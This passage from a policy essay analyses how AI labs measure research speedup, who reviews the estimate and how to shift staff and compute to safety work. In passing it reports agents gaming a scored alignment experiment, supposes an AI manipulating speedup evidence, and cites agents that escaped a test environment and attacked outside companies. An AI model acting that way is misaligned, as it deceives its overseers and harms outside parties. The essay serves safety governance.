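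It was also easy to miss. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. The company said it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied, and that further reports would follow.

### The incentives behind each reading

A lab may have reasons to report a high speedup to investors and a low one in its risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An investor who believes this will see a doubling as good news, but disclosing one in a risk report brings the company extra obligations and unwelcome questions.

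Anthropic's readings fit that pattern, with the lowest in its safety documents and the highest in a prospectus. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic slanted its readings, because the prospectus also came last, when the evidence for a doubling was strongest. A more flattering explanation is that US law makes a company liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on disclosing anything that might soon be true. A voluntary risk report carries no comparable penalty for describing a 1.97x reading as short of a doubling.

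2026 was also a fairly easy test, because meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to take researchers away from its next model. A speedup trigger would require that, and managers who stood to lose a fifth of their staff would look much harder for reasons to treat 1.97x as falling short of the threshold.

### Publishing the estimate and fixing the method

The simplest remedy is for a lab to publish its central estimate, its range and its probability that the true speedup is above the threshold. For July 15, Anthropic could have reported 1.97x for that indicator, with a range such as 1.4x to 2.7x and a probability of slightly under 50%. Readers could then have applied their own standard. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to do this, since Anthropic published "at least 1.5x" only weeks later and rivals can't learn how to go faster from a single ratio.

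A lab can still easily skew a published number if it can choose afterward how to calculate it. In seven months Anthropic went from estimating AI's overall effect to using leading indicators, then a benchmark slope, then expectations for future models. It may have had good reasons for each step, but outsiders can't tell whether a change in the reading reflects a change in the lab's pace.

A lab that adopts a speedup trigger should therefore write down beforehand:

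- the indicators it will use and how it will combine them
- the baseline period
- the assumptions for converting labor uplift to overall progress
- the dates on which it will take readings
- the probability of a doubling at which it will act

A lab will sometimes need to change its method, because tests saturate and definitions turn out to be flawed, as Anthropic found with its threshold. When it does, it should calculate the next reading with both the old and new methods and publish the results. The July revision would have drawn little suspicion if the August report had shown that the old wording gave the same answer. Mowshowitz accepts that labs must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants much stronger justification when a model is about to cross a limit those rules set.

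A forecast needs the same treatment. If on November 10 Anthropic had named a model, an expected acceleration and a date, even in a sealed document held by METR, it could later show that the forecast had been honest.

The lab should also make sure that people can redo the central calculation without AI. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends that labs at this threshold take seriously the possibility that an AI has manipulated key evidence. A speedup reading is an obvious target, because a low one would leave more researchers building the next model and fewer checking the current one. The models of 2026 probably aren't manipulating the reading, but it takes almost no effort to keep a spreadsheet of scores and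 dates from which a person can redo the calculation in an afternoon.

### What outside reviewers are allowed to check

Anthropic's rules for external review are quite strong where they apply. The company must choose reviewers who have expertise, hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and don't depend entirely on continued work for it and similar companies for their success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve them. Reviewers get the risk report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are justified, and whether any bear on their disagreements with the company.

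However, the rules are circular, because Anthropic's own estimate determines whether anyone has to check that estimate. Full outside review is mandatory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated R&D threshold. In August, Anthropic's estimate was just below two, so it did not have to get any outside review. The Trust could have requested one anyway but, as Mowshowitz notes, it had not. METR reviewed the section on automated R&D because Anthropic had voluntarily given it access for a larger study.

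Even the November determination may not close this gap. Anthropic based it on future models and said that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, so on a literal reading no existing model is "highly capable". But the policy separately promises some external review of risk reports once the threshold is met, and Anthropic seems unlikely to rely on the literal reading now. A better rule would require outside review well before the threshold is met, for example whenever the lab's own range includes it.

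Confidentiality is a harder limit. Reviewers may not disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and most of the evidence about research speed is of this kind. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's assessment is that the evidence could speed up other developers. This deserves some weight, since faster rivals would worsen the problem the trigger is meant to address. But much of the information would still be useful in a form that helps rivals less. Anthropic could publish algorithmic efficiency as an index, with 2024 set to 100, which would show when progress sped up without showing how. It could also release the full data after a year, when the methods are no longer new.

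Another option is to show the data to people who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena is a heavy-handed way to get numbers that a lab should measure every few months. A regulator with a standing right to see them could get them with less publicity.

Outside reviewers now work on better terms. When METR reviewed a different part of the August report, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and one point of method in response to feedback. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight.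 For the November documents, METR had far more data and could disclose its reliance on redacted evidence, so readers could at least allow for it. A veto is much worse, because it keeps readers from learning that the review exists.

Outside review has also been slow. METR's review of the February report came in May, about three months later, and the November review came sixteen weeks after the date that the August report describes. In sixteen weeks at double speed, a lab makes progress that would have taken more than seven months at its old rate. If a lab shared its raw indicators every month, reviewers could update an existing analysis instead of starting from a finished report.

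### Who declares the threshold met

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on each risk report and what follows from it. The scaling officer also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and the two propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The same two people can therefore propose the threshold's wording, interpret it and decide whether the company has met it. The yearly outside review that the company commissions covers only procedural compliance, so it could catch a late risk report but not a misleading sentence in one.

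Employees are a more promising check. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. So a fair number of people could have seen in August that the private estimate was close to two, but they presumably still have to keep the figures confidential. Access has also narrowed. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all regular-clearance staff, who now get a minimally redacted version.

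The Trust is the natural body to declare a threshold met, since it can already demand an outside review. But Mowshowitz reads the share-offering documents as letting the founders overrule it with employees' support, and he considers it more a governance body than a safety body.

It would be better if the lab and an outside reviewer each estimated the probability of a doubling from the same data, and the response began if either estimate passed the agreed level. An overcautious reviewer could then cause a false alarm, which is acceptable when the response is only to move some researchers for a few months. A reviewer might also be lenient with a lab to keep its access, so the lab should commit to several years of access and use at least two reviewers.

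## Turning the signal into more labor for safety research

A lab that acts on its speedup measurement can shift researchers, AI agents, the inference compute that runs those agents, and experiment compute to safety research. Some of these take days to move and others take months, and a safety team can use only a limited amount well at once.

### How quickly each resource moves

Inference compute can move the fastest, within a week, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra. Agents move with the compute, since the lab only has to give them different tasks. Experiment compute takes longer to move because training runs already under way may have weeks to go and safety teams need experiments ready to run.

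Researchers take longer to move to safety work than agents or compute. An engineer who builds training infrastructure could probably learn to build monitoring tools in three months, but learning to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers may well take longer. Newcomers also need help from existing staff. If 200 researchers join a safety team of 100 and each needs five hours of help a week, every experienced member spends ten hours of a 40-hour week helping them. A lab would do better to send agents and compute first and then move people one group at a time.

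In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public metrics, including how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between July 13 and 20, while AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Outsiders can use the 6% as a rough baseline for later figures, but it doesn't measure safety's share of labor, because a team that mostly reads transcripts and writes tests may need little compute per person.

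### A sizing rule

How many people should move? One reasonable goal is to keep safety output in step with capability progress, so that each step in capability gets as much safety work as it did before AI helped. If *s* is the safety share and *U*ₛ is the labor uplift in safety work, a lab with a fixed workforce produces safety work in proportion to *s* × *U*ₛ. For that to grow as fast as progress acceleration *P*, the new share has to be

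$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} \times \frac{P}{U_s}$$

The table applies this to a lab that starts at 10%. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured *U*ₛ at any lab.

| Progress acceleration | Safety uplift 1.3x | Safety uplift 2x | Safety uplift 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 10% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 2x | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 3x | 23% | 15% | 7.5% |

So a doubling of progress is not by itself a reason to move anyone. If safety researchers also get twice as much done, the share stays at 10%. If their uplift is only 1.3x, it rises to about 15%. The right share is also very uncertain. The rows cover the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic, and across those rows, with safety uplift between 1.3x and 2x, the share could be from 6.5% to 23%.

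The rule is even less favorable to a shift if AI helps both kinds of research equally. Under the equal-weights formula, a doubling implies a ninefold labor uplift. If safety work got the same uplift, the rule would let the lab cut its safety share to about 2%. That seems far too low, partly because the rule treats safety research as if it needed no compute.

Suppose instead that safety output depends equally on labor and experiment compute, and that the uplift is 2x. The lab would then need 20% of its staff on safety if it moved only people, but 14% of both staff and compute if it moved them in the same proportion. With an uplift of 1.3x, it would need 31% of staff alone, or about 18% of both. A lab that moves staff to safety should therefore move compute with them.

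Another argument for a larger share is that each step in capability may need more safety work than the last. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, discussing the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies. He thinks a more capable swarm that was no more misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage, so a failure rate that is tolerable in today's models may be intolerable in next year's. If each step takes 1.5 times as much safety work as before, the share rises from 10% to 15% even when safety uplift matches progress. The 1.5 is a guess, but it would be surprising if the true figure were below one.

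### Does AI speed up safety research less?

The rest of the case for a shift depends on *U*ₛ being low. One forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. They rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including task length, how much insight the tasks need and how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked. The weighted averages were 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

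The biggest difference in feedback is that someone trying to make training cheaper can measure the result by timing a run, while someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea was any good. The forecaster also thought that capabilities work involves more routine engineering, that labs would make more money by automating it, and that a misaligned AI would have more reason to sabotage safety work.

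The safety and capabilities ratings overlap. Building software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. But research on better pretraining algorithms scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because it needs so much compute. Compute and feedback have equal weights in the model and nearly cancel out. If the weight on compute were doubled, the gap between the two averages would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.15. A larger weight is easy to defend, since many AI researchers consider compute the main constraint on capabilities progress.

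The forecast is also informal. The forecaster spent about a week on it, used chatbots to help fill in some of the ratings, and warned that the weights were very uncertain. It is best read as a list of reasons to expect a difference, the strongest of which is feedback.

### Agents on a safety problem with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows what happens when the feedback is good. In its experiment, a small model taught a larger one, standing in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. The score was the fraction of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's best possible performance that the student recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could at best reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

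The two researchers who recovered 23% worked on improving four promising methods from earlier papers. The agents that recovered 97% were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a place to run code, a forum for sharing results and a server that scored its ideas. They did best when each copy started from a different vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

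The best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't seen, recovering 94% of the gap in math and 47% in coding, but the second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also cheated. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

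In a later, more encouraging experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favors Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score.

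The result that matters most for a lab came from a nearly full-scale test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So the failure to transfer in April may have been a limit of that method or of the earlier model. However, Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

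These experiments make it hard to defend a low estimate of uplift for safety work that has a benchmark, but they provide much less evidence about safety work without one. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test, and a safety team should probably worry about those most.

A lab should therefore apply the sizing rule to each kind of work separately. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its labor on safety, half on work that has a clear score and gets a 4x uplift, and half on work that gets 1.2x. If progress doubles and the lab needs both kinds of work, it needs 2.5% of its labor on the first and 8.3% on the second. The total of 10.8% is close to the original 10%, but most of it should now go to the work with the lower uplift. Applying the rule to the average uplift of 2.6x would instead give a safety share of only 7.7%.

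That work also limits how many agents a safety team can use. In its full write-up of the April experiment, Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. The evaluations that models designed for METR in November were useless, which suggests that agents can't yet do this themselves. Someone also has to inspect the results. In the later experiment, a monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and Anthropic doubts that future models' cheating will be as visible. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many transcripts to check. The first people a lab moves should probably build evaluations and review agents' work. Some capabilities researchers would be good at this because they already design benchmarks.

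### What Anthropic planned for a doubling

When Anthropic determined in November that it had met its doubling threshold, its policy already listed what the company would do. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, systematic alignment assessments, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for problems. It also promises better internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. All of this takes labor, but the policy doesn't set a share of labor for safety. It makes one officer responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't define "sufficient". OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise requires safeguards at its two levels.

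Anthropic had already finished one of these tasks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company met its goal for testing safeguards, five weeks before the determination and almost three months before the deadline. Finishing early was good for safety, but it meant that part of the response required no new effort when the threshold was met. A safety share would be harder to meet in advance because it has to hold for as long as the speedup lasts.

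Anthropic came closer to reallocating labor on November 30, when it adopted what it called a first small step toward a speed limit. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

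Making capabilities teams wait 14 days for each new model would slow overall progress very little. Suppose a new frontier model arrives every eight weeks and makes researchers 1.25 times as productive as the last one did. Capabilities teams would then spend a quarter of the time with four-fifths of the labor they could have had. At a doubled pace, with equal weights, that would lower overall progress by about 2%. A 60-day wait would have a larger effect, since capabilities teams would always be at least one model behind.

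Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants Anthropic to stop altogether and finds the offer almost too inadequate to discuss. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and actually fewer, because each would delay the next model by less than its full length.

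The two-week wait also gives safety researchers nothing extra, because they could have used the new model from the first day anyway. Anthropic could use the wait to shift resources to safety by reserving the new model's research compute for safety teams during that time. The pretraining delay likewise shifts resources to safety only if safety teams get the idle chips. If the chips go to other capabilities experiments, the delay could even speed up software progress.

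### Calls to pace the whole industry

The idea of slowing down together gained support in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

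In August the Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to make the request more precise. It proposes that policymakers identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a threshold is crossed, government would encourage labs to move talent and compute away from those activities. The resources could go toward safety, which for IFP includes making society more resilient to new AI capabilities, or toward wider use of existing AI.

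The second destination, serving customers, makes the proposal much easier for a company to accept because it earns money, but it also makes the proposal less effective at increasing safety work. A lab could comply by moving a tenth of its research compute to its paid products, which would slow its next model slightly and add no safety research. This option fits IFP's aim, which is broader than a speedup trigger's, but a lab that uses the proposal with a speedup trigger should require that a minimum share of the moved compute go to safety.

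IFP finds empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but says the arguments about risk, and about pacing as the remedy, are mostly qualitative. IFP therefore favors preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small, such as better government monitoring and technology for verifying what AI chips are doing.

In September, Amodei went further and argued that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also slow how fast capabilities improve. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access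 at every lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei promised to redouble the company's safety work but didn't say how many people or how much compute it would get.

### Losing ground to rivals

The main objection to one lab shifting labor to safety on its own is that its competitors won't do the same. Anthropic gives this reason in its policy for not following its own industry-wide recommendations unconditionally. If a careful lab stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would prefer that all of them slow down, but is better off racing whatever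 the others do.

In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company wouldn't pace on its own, apart from accepting evaluators. It did pace on its own a month later, but only by the small amounts above.

The objection is much stronger against a pause than against a modest shift in labor. Raising the safety share from 10% to 15% takes about 6% of the labor from capabilities teams. With the equal-weights formula, a lab at double pace then makes about 2% less overall progress, which puts it eight days behind after a year. If it moves experiment compute in the same proportion, it falls about two weeks behind. Even a safety share of 31% would put it only about five weeks behind if it didn't move compute. These estimates are a little low, because having slightly worse models also slows a lab's research slightly and the lag can build up, but a delay of about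 eight days a year is still a poor reason to refuse the shift to 15%.

Neglecting safety can also slow research. The July incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Better monitoring that prevents one such pause could easily save as much research time as it took to build.

Amodei's answer is that a leading company can influence others to adopt its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but notes that a company racing to stay in front also pushes its rivals to race. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, and that a lab in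 second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one. A safety share suits this strategy because a recruit can easily ask another lab for its figure.

Others want governments, or the labs collectively, to decide. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the labs to work together. Amodei cautions that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Suspicion of the leading lab's motives is reasonable, but it is a reason to pass a law that binds every lab, which Amodei says he wants too.

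Until there is such a law, a lab can make part of its response depend on its competitors. Anthropic already does this for delays. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several labs are close in capability but have uneven safety measures.

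A speedup trigger could cover that case with two levels of response. The lab would raise its safety share to perhaps 15% whatever its rivals did, and to 25% once they made the same commitment. Each lab would need to know that the others had moved people, and embedded evaluators could check this. They would have to look at the work as well as the job titles, because a lab could reach 15% by reclassifying the people who train its models to follow instructions. The simplest test is to pick projects at random from those the lab now counts as safety and check what their researchers and chips were doing three months earlier.
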